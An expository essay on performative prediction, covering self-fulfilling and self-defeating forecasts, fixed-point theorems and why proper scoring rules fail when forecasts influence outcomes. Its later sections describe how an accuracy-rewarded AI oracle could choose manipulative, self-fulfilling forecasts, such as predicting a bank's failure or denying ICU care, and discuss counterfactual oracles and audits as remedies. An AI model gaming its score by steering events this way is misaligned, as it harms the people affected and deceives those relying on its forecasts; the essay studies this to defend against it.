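# Can a Powerful Predictor or Manipulator Make an Agent's Predictions Unreliable?

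## What makes a prediction reliable, and how can another agent spoil it?

Theories of forecasting and of rational belief usually treat the person who makes a prediction as an onlooker whose opinion doesn't affect what happens. This is close to true of a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't change whether it rains. It is much less true of an economist whose forecasts move markets, or of anyone whose opinions interest a person with the means to exploit them. If somebody else can read her predictions, choose what she sees, tamper with her thinking or work out in advance what she will believe, her predictions may go wrong however well she reasons.

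In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasting work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* and call a prediction's causal influence on its own target *performativity*. Whether Morgenstern's pessimism was justified depends largely on what we require of a prediction.

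### Credences and evidence

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that her train will be late has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. Her credences before she receives a piece of evidence are her *prior*. Bayesians, who think of rational belief in terms of probabilities, hold that when she learns evidence E, her new credence in a proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E. This rule is called *conditionalization*.

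new credence in A = P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Suppose a woman divides her credence over four possibilities. She gives 0.24 to rain with a falling barometer, 0.06 to rain with a steady one, 0.16 to a dry day with a falling barometer and 0.54 to a dry day with a steady one. Her credence in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. She then looks at the barometer and sees that it is falling. Both "steady" possibilities drop to zero, and she scales up the remaining 0.24 and 0.16 by a common factor until they sum to 1. They become 0.6 and 0.4, so her credence in rain has doubled to 0.6.

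The rule requires E to include all the evidence she has just received, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states. If she read the barometer herself, E is roughly "the barometer is falling". If a neighbour who sells umbrellas told her, E must also include the fact that he chose to tell her.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to test forecasts against events is to check their *calibration*, the agreement between forecasts and frequencies. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance on each of ten days and it rains on three of them, her forecasts match the frequency. Ten days are too few to establish much, and Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defines calibration over a long run, in which rain should fall on 30% of all the days to which she gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other figure she uses. He cites evidence that experienced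 weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated, and proves that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be well calibrated herself. Dawid also mentions that calibration is sometimes called "reliability", a word that covers more in everyday use.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. As Dawid points out, one who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated, but she would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. A measure of accuracy has to reflect how close each forecast came to what happened. The best known is the *Brier score*, named after Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

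Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried the score on ten actual forecasts, covering ten occasions on which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. (Brier's own figures, 0.19 and 0.42, are twice as large because he counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".) The constant forecast would have been perfectly calibrated but had more than twice the error.

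A forecaster can also be accurate but miscalibrated. Suppose she says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. She is miscalibrated because it always rains after she says 90%, but her Brier score is an excellent 0.01.

Brier also worried about forecasters who hedge or play the system, announcing something other than what they think because it scores better. His score removes the temptation. Let p be the forecaster's credence in rain and r the figure she reports. Her expected score is

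p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not contain r, so her report cannot change it. The first is smallest when r = p. With a credence of 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.3, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she says the day will certainly be dry. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports her true credence. The Brier score is one of several such rules.

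This proof holds p fixed while r varies. If announcing rain altered the chance of rain, the second term would also depend on the report, and the proof would fail. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. Most work on scoring rules assumes the same.

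### The pure observer

The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls an agent a *pure observer* if the agent's beliefs neither cause the facts they concern nor give evidence about them. The causal condition is the more obvious one. Believing that it will rain does not make it rain, but a nervous speaker who is convinced that she will stumble over her words may stumble because of that belief.

The evidential half requires that an agent's holding a belief give her no information about the matter beyond what her evidence already gave her. Suppose a man at a party feels certain that he is sober enough to drive. His certainty does not make him drunk, but it may well be a symptom of drinking. Anyone who knows how alcohol affects judgement, including the man himself, should therefore treat his certainty as evidence against his being sober enough to drive.

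Philosophers who defend the rules of probability on grounds of accuracy make the closely related assumption that the state of the world does not depend on which option the agent chooses, in this case which set of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this act-state independence. Greaves and others have built puzzle cases in which it fails, including some where a mind-reader makes a proposition true or false based on what the agent believes about it.

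### Four ways to interfere

Mind-readers are rare, but a more capable party has humbler means of getting between a person and the truth.

**The other agent can read the forecast and act on it.** A traffic service predicts that a certain road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A forecast can also help make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) describes a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Neither case requires anyone to intend harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the traffic service and the drivers are not adversaries, which allows more remedies, such as learning from past data how long the alternative route really takes. An agent that waits for the forecast in order to do the opposite is harder to deal with.

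Another agent can spoil a prediction by selecting the evidence. Suppose a letting agent photographs a flat's sunny living room and leaves out the damp bedroom. The photographs are genuine, but a prospective tenant makes a mistake if she updates only on the fact that the living room is sunny, because she has also learned that the letting agent chose to show her that room rather than the others.

**It alters the agent's mind.** A casino serves a gambler free drinks, and he grows more confident in his next bet. The photographs gave the tenant at least some information, but the drinks change the gambler's credence without his learning any proposition E on which he could conditionalize.

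**It has already predicted the agent and arranged the world accordingly.** A mother knows that her daughter will look for the birthday presents in the wardrobe, so last week she hid them in the cellar. The girl's belief moves nothing, since the presents were in the cellar before she gave the matter a thought. But her belief is a sign of where they are not, and if she knew her mother well enough she could use it as one. (Her mother might have foreseen that too.)

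The traffic forecast violates the causal half of the pure-observer assumption, and the birthday presents violate the evidential half. The letting agent and the casino work differently because they don't change the facts. The letting agent doesn't affect how damp the flat is, and neither does the tenant's opinion. These cases instead violate a companion assumption, usually unstated, that evidence reaches the observer for reasons unconnected with what someone wants her to conclude, and that only evidence changes her mind.

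### Why being watched does no harm by itself

A cleverer agent can know what one believes without making one's predictions unreliable. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a related distinction in 1954. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, they separated private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events.

However, publication is only a rough guide to whether another agent can spoil a prediction. The risk arises when the outcome, the evidence or the predicting agent's own state of mind depends on what the observer learns. An astronomer can publish her forecast of an eclipse without affecting the eclipse, but a poker player's private guess about the next bet affects the game if her opponent can read it off her face.

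We can make this precise for outcomes with a *response function* f, where f(p) is the true chance of the event once the forecast p has been made. If f is flat, the chance is the same for every p, and the forecaster's problem is like ordinary weather forecasting, however intelligent her readers are. Boeken and colleagues call a target with this property forecast-invariant. The size of the response also matters. A forecast of 30% is still nearly right if a reader's response raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.31, but badly wrong if it raises the chance to 0.9.

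The same test applies to evidence and to tampering. Someone may know everything about the tenant's hopes and prejudices, but if he can't influence which photographs she sees, or affect her in any other way, his knowledge can't skew her opinion of the flat. A system that predicted her every thought but did nothing with the predictions would be equally harmless. Intelligence makes interference more effective when there is some way to interfere.

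### Three meanings of "unreliable"

Where there is a way, the damage can take different forms, and arguments about powerful predictors often slide between them.

A forecaster may become *miscalibrated*. Suppose the bank gives 1,000 applicants a default risk of 10% and sets their interest rates accordingly, but 150 of them default. The default rate after the bank acted on its estimate was therefore 15%. The bank can see this kind of error in its records and try to correct for it, although a higher estimate may lead to a higher interest rate and still more defaults.

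Her forecasts may instead be *inaccurate*, meaning that they have a poor Brier score, even if they remain calibrated. A goalkeeper who has studied a striker's habits can forecast fairly well which way the next penalty will go. If the striker finds out and starts deciding by a mental coin toss, the goalkeeper can do no better than forecast 50% every time. That forecast is calibrated, but it scores 0.25 on every kick, and further study won't improve it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a different reason not to settle for calibration. According to the paper, forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape what happens, but they can sometimes perform better by steering events. A video site does something similar when it predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of her page, where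 she is more likely to click on it.

Finally, a correct forecast may be *impossible*. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it equals the probability of the event after the forecast is published, and in some situations no number meets that condition. In their simplified epidemic example, if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the actual probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every possible forecast is wrong.

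More data or a better prior would not help this forecaster, since she may know exactly how the government will respond and still be unable to announce a correct forecast. Her best possible Brier score is 0.25, which she gets by forecasting exactly one half. The government then does nothing, and the cases come.

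## Can a prediction that changes its own outcome still come true?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. A rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton invented the bank to represent the hundreds of real banks that collapsed in the 1930s.

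Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes it true. In his example of a bank run, the rumour was false at first, because the bank would otherwise have survived for years. But once the bank had failed, anyone who had spread the rumour could claim to have been right all along.

One of Merton's examples of racial prejudice shows how hard it is to detect that a belief has brought about its own confirmation. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could then find jobs only with employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. But in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers, strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared. The unionists could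 not have learned this from their own experience, because they had only seen what happened when Black workers were excluded.

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour. This case seemed to make public forecasting hopeless.

### Allowing for the forecast's own effect

Suppose a water company forecasts the chance that a town will run short of water in August. If it announced a chance of zero, nobody would save water and the true chance would be 80%. Every ten points it adds to the forecast persuades residents to save enough to cut the true chance by five points. The response function is therefore

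f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The company announces 80%, residents save water, and the chance falls to 40%. If it had foreseen this and announced 40%, residents would have saved less and the chance would have been 60%. Announcing 60% would have made it 50%, and so on. It looks as though the company can never announce a figure that stays correct once residents react to it.

The company can instead look for a forecast p for which f(p) = p. Solving 0.8 − 0.5p = p gives p ≈ 0.533. If the company announces 53.3%, residents save just enough water to make the chance 53.3%. A forecast with this property is a *fixed point* of the response function.

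Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under quite general conditions there is a forecast that comes true even though publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year. Grunberg and Modigliani's example was a commodity market, where a published price forecast changes what suppliers expect and hence the price itself. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani wrote the actual price as a function of the published one and proved that the two are equal for at least one published price if the function is continuous and its values are bounded. A continuous function has no jumps, so a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

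The proof is short when the forecast is the probability of a single event. Let f be any continuous function from [0,1] to itself, where f(p) is the true chance of the event when the forecast is p. Let g(p) = f(p) − p be the amount by which the true chance exceeds the forecast.

- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0 because a probability cannot be negative.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because a probability cannot exceed 1.
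- g is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it cannot get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere. At that point f(p) = p.

In a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal. Forecasters often have to predict several quantities together, such as the vote shares of five parties, and then they need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex region of n-dimensional space into itself. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

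Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. If an economist could work out what would happen, including how people would react to her forecast, publishing it would not by itself make a correct forecast impossible.

### One bank with three correct forecasts

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Suppose an agency publishes the chance that a bank will fail within a year, and depositors respond as follows:

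f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

If the agency forecasts no chance of failure, the bank still has a 5% chance of failing for ordinary reasons. Depositors hardly react to small changes in a low forecast, but they become much more nervous as it approaches one half. If the agency declares failure certain, the chance is 95%. A forecast p is correct when it equals f(p), the chance of failure after the forecast is announced. This happens at three values of p, about 0.06, exactly 0.50 and about 0.94.

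Now suppose the agency doesn't know f. It publishes one forecast for a large group of such banks, waits to see what proportion fail, and publishes that proportion as its next forecast. If it starts at 40%, about 37% fail. It then announces 37%, and 32% fail. Its later forecasts fall through roughly 27, 21, 16, 11, 8 and 7% before settling at about 6%. If the agency starts at 60%, its forecasts rise through 63, 68, 73, 79, 84, 89, 92 and 93% and settle at 94%.

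The slope of f explains this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope there. Here the slope is

f′(p) = 5.4p(1 − p)

which is 0.3 at both outer fixed points. A forecast one percentage point away from either of them will be only about 0.3 points away after the next round. At the middle fixed point the slope is 1.35, so a one-point error grows to 1.35 points, then to about 1.8, and the forecasts drift off towards one end. In general, repeated re-forecasting approaches a fixed point from nearby if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if the slope is steeper than that in either direction.

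Both agencies would see their forecasts improve every year until each was almost perfectly calibrated, even though 59 in every 1,000 banks would fail under one and 941 under the other. Their Brier scores would also be the same, because the expected score at a fixed point is p(1 − p), which is about 0.056 at both ends. The middle forecast scores worse, at 0.25.

An agency that knows f therefore cannot choose between announcing 6% and 94% on accuracy alone. The choice largely determines whether the bank survives. An agency paid by the bank's competitor could announce 94% and ruin the bank, and nobody could show from the agency's record that it had ever been wrong.

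A government can also change f itself, which was Merton's remedy. Insuring deposits gives customers less reason to run. Suppose it reduces the 0.9 in the formula to 0.6. The function then has a single fixed point, at about 0.055. Even an agency that starts by announcing 90% will see failures of 63, 47, 32, 20, 11 and 7% in successive rounds, eventually settling at about 5.5%. Merton reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, but only 28 a year in the twelve years after the United States introduced federal deposit insurance. He also credits other banking laws, and many of the weakest banks had presumably closed by then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to insurance.

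### Learning from data that the forecasts have changed

By issuing last year's failure rate each year, the agency does a simple version of what lenders and websites do when they regularly retrain a predictive model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which includes the example of the bank whose interest rates affect who defaults, sets out a theory of this process. It uses θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model.

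They distinguish two standards that a model might meet. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself brings about. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when we judge every model on the data that it would itself bring about. In symbols, with "loss" for whatever measure of error the modeller uses:

- θ is stable if it minimizes, over all alternatives θ′, the expected loss of θ′ on D(θ).
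- θ is optimal if it minimizes, over all alternatives θ′, the expected loss of θ′ on D(θ′).

With the Brier score and a single event, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Retraining doesn't change a forecast there, because it already matches the data. But a stable forecast may not be optimal. The uninsured bank's stable forecast of 5.9% has an expected score of 0.056. If the agency announced 1.4% instead, depositors would be calmer, the bank's chance of failing would fall to about 5.1%, and the expected score would improve to 0.049. An agency that wants a good score therefore has a reason to understate the risk, even though its forecast would be wrong.

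The 2020 paper also gives a condition under which repeated retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model. It involves three constants:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can shift. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
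- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters move. It ensures that the loss has one clear minimum.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, because each round then multiplies the distance between the current model and the stable one by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

For the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. When the forecast is a single number, ε is the steepest slope of the response function. For the uninsured bank, ε is 1.35, which violates the condition, and retraining can settle on either of two forecasts. With insurance, ε is 0.9, and retraining leads to the same forecast from every starting point. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may still converge when ε is somewhat above 1.

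Many real responses violate this condition. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed cut-off. A pupil just below the cut-off then gets help that a pupil just above it doesn't, so the response jumps and no finite ε can describe it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this restriction for predictions that affect outcomes but not the characteristics of the people concerned. It shows how to find stable predictors for yes-or-no outcomes however abruptly people respond, as long as the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, about as fast as in ordinary statistical learning. The result would cover the school, where a prediction doesn't alter a pupil's past marks,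 but not a lender whose interest rates change who applies for a loan.

Perdomo also shows that a stable forecasting strategy can score badly. Suppose the true chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure will be right on average and, for practical purposes, perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score will be about 0.25, as bad as the worst fixed forecast. If she always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her score would be 0.01. She would get the same score by always announcing 100%.

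Someone who looked only at the data could easily miss this because, according to the paper, the outcomes look exactly as they would if the forecaster had no influence and were simply good at her job. Merton's unionists similarly failed to see their own influence on what they experienced.

### Objections to the fixed-point argument

The philosopher Roger Buck took the argument to depend on repeated correction, in which people's reactions falsify each adjusted forecast in turn. He argued that correct public prediction is possible provided the sequence of forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem concerns whether a correct forecast exists, and a fixed point can exist even if no sequence of corrections leads to it. Suppose the townspeople respond to the water company so strongly that f(p) = 1 − p. A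 forecast of 80% is then corrected to 20% and back again forever, but 50% is still a correct forecast. Their reply is right, but it makes the theorem less useful to a forecaster who can find the fixed point only by trial and error.

Other critics have attacked the use of continuous functions. Barrow (1998) objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* (*In short*) that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. He was answering a review by the economist Steven Durlauf, who thought that this criticism of Simon missed the point. A simple case supports Barrow. A contrary child turns right when told that she will turn left, and left when told that she will turn right. *Fixed points and free will* notes that whenever at least two actions are possible, one can define an agent who always does something other than what she is told she will do.

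In a large group, however, a prediction that affects the outcome can still be almost exactly right. Suppose a pollster tells 10,000 voters how many of them will vote for a certain candidate, and raising the announced number by one never changes the actual number by more than one. The actual number minus the announced number is zero or positive if he announces 0, and zero or negative if he announces 10,000. This difference changes by at most two at each step, so even though votes come in whole numbers, some announcement must be within one vote of the actual number. Large errors can be unavoidable when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, as when a government imposes restrictions as soon as a forecast passes one half.

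Whether people's responses contain such jumps is an empirical question. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes the related objection that Simon's proof rests on sociological assumptions, and that the mathematics does not answer the claim that social prediction differs in kind from prediction in physics. Simon replied in the same journal that year and returned to the subject in 1997. The criticism seems fair against anyone who thinks Brouwer's theorem alone shows that elections are predictable. But it doesn't undermine the conditional claim that a correct forecast exists if voters respond continuously, which is enough to refute the view that a public forecast must always defeat itself.

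The assumptions can also fail in less contrived economic settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model in which many markets settle their prices together under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it drew on a very narrow class of data.

The most practical difficulty is that the forecaster has to know f, which, Palacio-Vera stresses, includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the water company's customers take its announcements only half as seriously as it assumes, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.25p. The correct forecast is then 64%. If the company announces 53.3% because it overestimates its customers' trust, the true chance will be about 67%.

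Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that this matters more in some situations than in others. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. People in the model revise their expectations when these turn out wrong. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. If they are all trackers, her credibility is the only obstacle. When they believe her completely, she can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private one was available, because the announcement determines what they do.

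Voters may move towards the candidate who is ahead (a *bandwagon effect*) or towards the one who is behind (an *underdog effect*). UCLA Anderson Review describes the bandwagon effect as well documented, but according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, scholars still dispute which of the two is the norm, and the answer may vary with the country and the type of election. A pollster may therefore not know whether announcing a lead will widen or narrow it, and so whether f slopes up or down. He can't easily find out by trial and error, because each election happens only once.

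## Does rewarding accuracy lead a forecaster to report what she believes?

In the example of the uninsured bank, the agency could improve its Brier score by understating the risk of failure. Other forecasters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a charity hires a consultant to say publicly how likely its appeal is to reach its target, and pays her more the better her Brier score. People give more readily to an appeal that they expect to succeed. If she announced 0%, the chance of success would be 30%, and every ten points she adds to her forecast raises the chance by five:

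f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Her belief about the appeal depends on what she is about to announce, so a forecast is honest only if she will still believe it after announcing it. The only such forecast is the fixed point, 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. If she instead declares success certain, donors respond and the true chance rises to 80%. She then has an 80% chance of scoring 0 and a 20% chance of scoring 1, so her expected score is 0.20. She therefore expects a greater reward for a forecast that she knows is 20 points too high.

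The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the proof that it rewards honesty holds the chance of the event fixed. When the chance depends on the report r, the expected score is

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second comes from uncertainty about the event, and even an honest forecaster incurs it. It is highest when the chance is one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The consultant, unlike a weather forecaster, can change it. If she announces 100%, she incurs a penalty of 0.04 for misreporting but lowers the second term from 0.24 to 0.16.

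If she exaggerates slightly and reports 61%, the true chance becomes 60.5%. The penalty for misreporting is only 0.000025, while the penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome falls by about 0.001. With this particular f, her total expected penalty simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1r, so she minimizes it by reporting 100%.

A forecaster who influences the outcome sometimes has little to gain by misreporting. The water company, whose forecasts lower the chance of a shortage, would get its best expected score by announcing 52.5% instead of the correct 53.3%. The improvement is only about 0.0001, because the chance of a shortage is close to 50% either way.

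### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that cases like the consultant's also arise under scoring rules other than the Brier score. In their model, an expert knows how her report will affect the outcome and chooses the report with the best expected score. The person who pays her knows the scoring rule but not f. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, and they consider *strictly proper* rules, under which only reporting her true belief gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence.

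They prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has no other fixed point and yet makes some dishonest report score better than the honest one. The response can be mild, with a slope that never reaches 1, so the problem can arise even without a runaway reaction like a bank run. Such response functions are not rare. If the response function is a smooth function drawn at random from any of a broad class of distributions, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being both honest and strictly between 0 and 1.

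A little calculus shows why. Let G(p) be the expected score for honestly reporting p, counted so that higher is better, and let g be the slope of G. A best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

The left side is the gap between the report and the true chance. It is zero only if f is flat at that point or g(p) is zero. For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, so an honest report is optimal only where a slight change in the forecast would not affect the chance, or where the chance is exactly one half. The equation also implies that if the slope of f is never steeper than L, the best report under the Brier score is at most L/2 from the truth. For example, if a forecaster's report moves the chance by at most one percentage point for every ten, then L = 0.1 and she will misreport by no more than five points.

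For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the lie as small as the charity wants. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, where g(p) = e^(Kp) with constant K. For these rules, g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the consultant's best report is at most L/K from the truth. Setting K to 50 guarantees that this report is within one percentage point of the truth. But a misreport near two-thirds then costs her e^(50/6), or about 4,000, times as much as one of the same size near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one region and a few cents in another, and they warn that an AI system trained on such a rule might predict badly where the stakes are low. They also prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee.

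When there are several fixed points, a tuned rule still favours one end of the range. The exponential rule above rewards the highest fixed point, whether the event is a successful appeal or a bank failure.

This remedy fails when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates. No proper scoring rule can then keep the error below a certain minimum for every response function of a given steepness. When influence is weak, that minimum grows at least in proportion to the steepness.

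To see how large the errors might be, the same researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes. They computed the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them; the other 52 took too long. The distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Random functions needn't resemble any real market or electorate, so these results show only that substantial errors don't require a contrived example.

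### The Predict-O-Matic

This research grew out of a worry about *oracle AI*, a proposed kind of system that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system sounds safer than one that acts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company is building a prediction machine, and an employee asks which forecast it will give if several would be self-fulfilling. The answer is the one with the lowest expected error.

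When a forecast affects the outcome, rewarding accuracy favors some futures over others, even though it sounds impartial. Suppose a bank would have a 6% chance of failing if the machine announced 6%, and a 97% chance if it announced 97%. The expected Brier scores are 0.056 and 0.029, and lower is better, so the machine announces 97% and the bank almost certainly fails. The machine can do this without representing the bank's failure as desirable. Hudson (2025) gives the extreme version of this worry in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

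Whether a real system would behave like this depends on how it makes its forecasts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski on the Alignment Forum, John_Maxwell (2019) doubted that self-fulfilling prophecies would arise by default. The machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as the machine itself, and the machine would then have no special reason to consider how its own answer affects events. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he accepted that even a system with only a crude outside view of itself, as something whose forecasts tend to come true, might produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

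Hudson describes several other routes. A system might search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score. If developers or markets keep the most accurate of many systems, they may select those that happen to influence events. A system trained entirely on past events, which it could not have affected, might go on maximizing its score in the same way once it can affect the events it predicts. These routes are plausible but have not been demonstrated, and none requires anyone to build a manipulator on purpose.

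### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If the trouble comes from people reading the forecast, one remedy is to score only the forecasts they don't read. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*. After the system produces an answer, a random device occasionally erases it before anyone sees it. When that happens, the designers wait for the outcome and score the answer. Otherwise, people read the answer and it isn't scored.

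The report can't affect the outcome in the scored cases, so the original proof of properness applies again. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the system gains nothing by influencing the first.

This method works only for questions the designers can settle after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer has been erased. The designers also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then have a reason to predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

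A counterfactual oracle's answer is also hard to interpret, because it assumes that nobody reads it. Suppose the charity's appeal has a 45% chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle gives 45%, the charity publishes it, and the donors' response raises the chance to 52.5%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who has read such an answer knows the assumption is false, so the answer describes the wrong world if what happens depends on what the reader comes to believe. The paper prefers to ask what will happen once someone has read the answer. This question usually has several correct answers, however, and picking one is itself a way of influencing events. The paper's alternative is an oracle that returns a set of answers.

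The objection is strongest when the reader wants to know what will happen. When she wants a warning, she should often ask what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that if we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want predictions that will prove false because we acted on them. A government deciding whether to impose restrictions wants to know how many infections there would be if it did nothing.

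### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Another approach lets people read every forecast but trains the system as if reading it did not affect the outcome. Repeated retraining does this by treating the latest outcomes as fixed when choosing the next forecast. If the consultant started at 100% and used this method, she would next announce 80%, then 70%, 65% and 62.5%, and settle at 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind, including repeated retraining under suitable conditions, lead to or near fixed points. They find the same in a model of a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader is small, the price ends up near a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the price to change the outcome.

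The resulting forecasts are honest, and the procedure doesn't favor the fixed point that is easiest to predict. But it can still lead to a harmful one. Retraining led the agency in the previous section to forecast 6% or 94% bank failures, depending on where it started. The approach also assumes that the system has learned to ignore its influence, which Hudson's routes give some reason to doubt.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor forecasts 90% for them, the unit provides the care and their actual chance is 20%, but if it forecasts 20%, the unit withholds the care and their actual chance is 90%. A predictor that keeps retraining on the results will swing back and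 forth across the threshold.

If the hospital managed to train the predictor to get the best possible score, the result would be worse. The predictor would report 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, for an expected Brier score of 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above 70%. Every patient of this type would go without the extra care, and nine in ten would die.

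### Changing what the forecaster is paid for

A more obvious response is to punish lying. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model in which the true chance moves part of the way towards the reported forecast. The consultant's case fits this model, since the original chance is 60% and moves halfway to the report. The further the report is from the original chance, the more likely it is to fail an audit and incur a fine.

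Audits reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Suppose the expected fine is k/2 times the squared distance between the consultant's report and 60%. Her best report is then 0.6 + 0.1/k, which is 70% when k = 1 and 61% when k = 10. She still gains from a small enough lie because the expected fine grows with the square of the lie, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Chan proves that some exaggeration remains under every strictly proper scoring rule unless the original chance is 0, ½ or 1.

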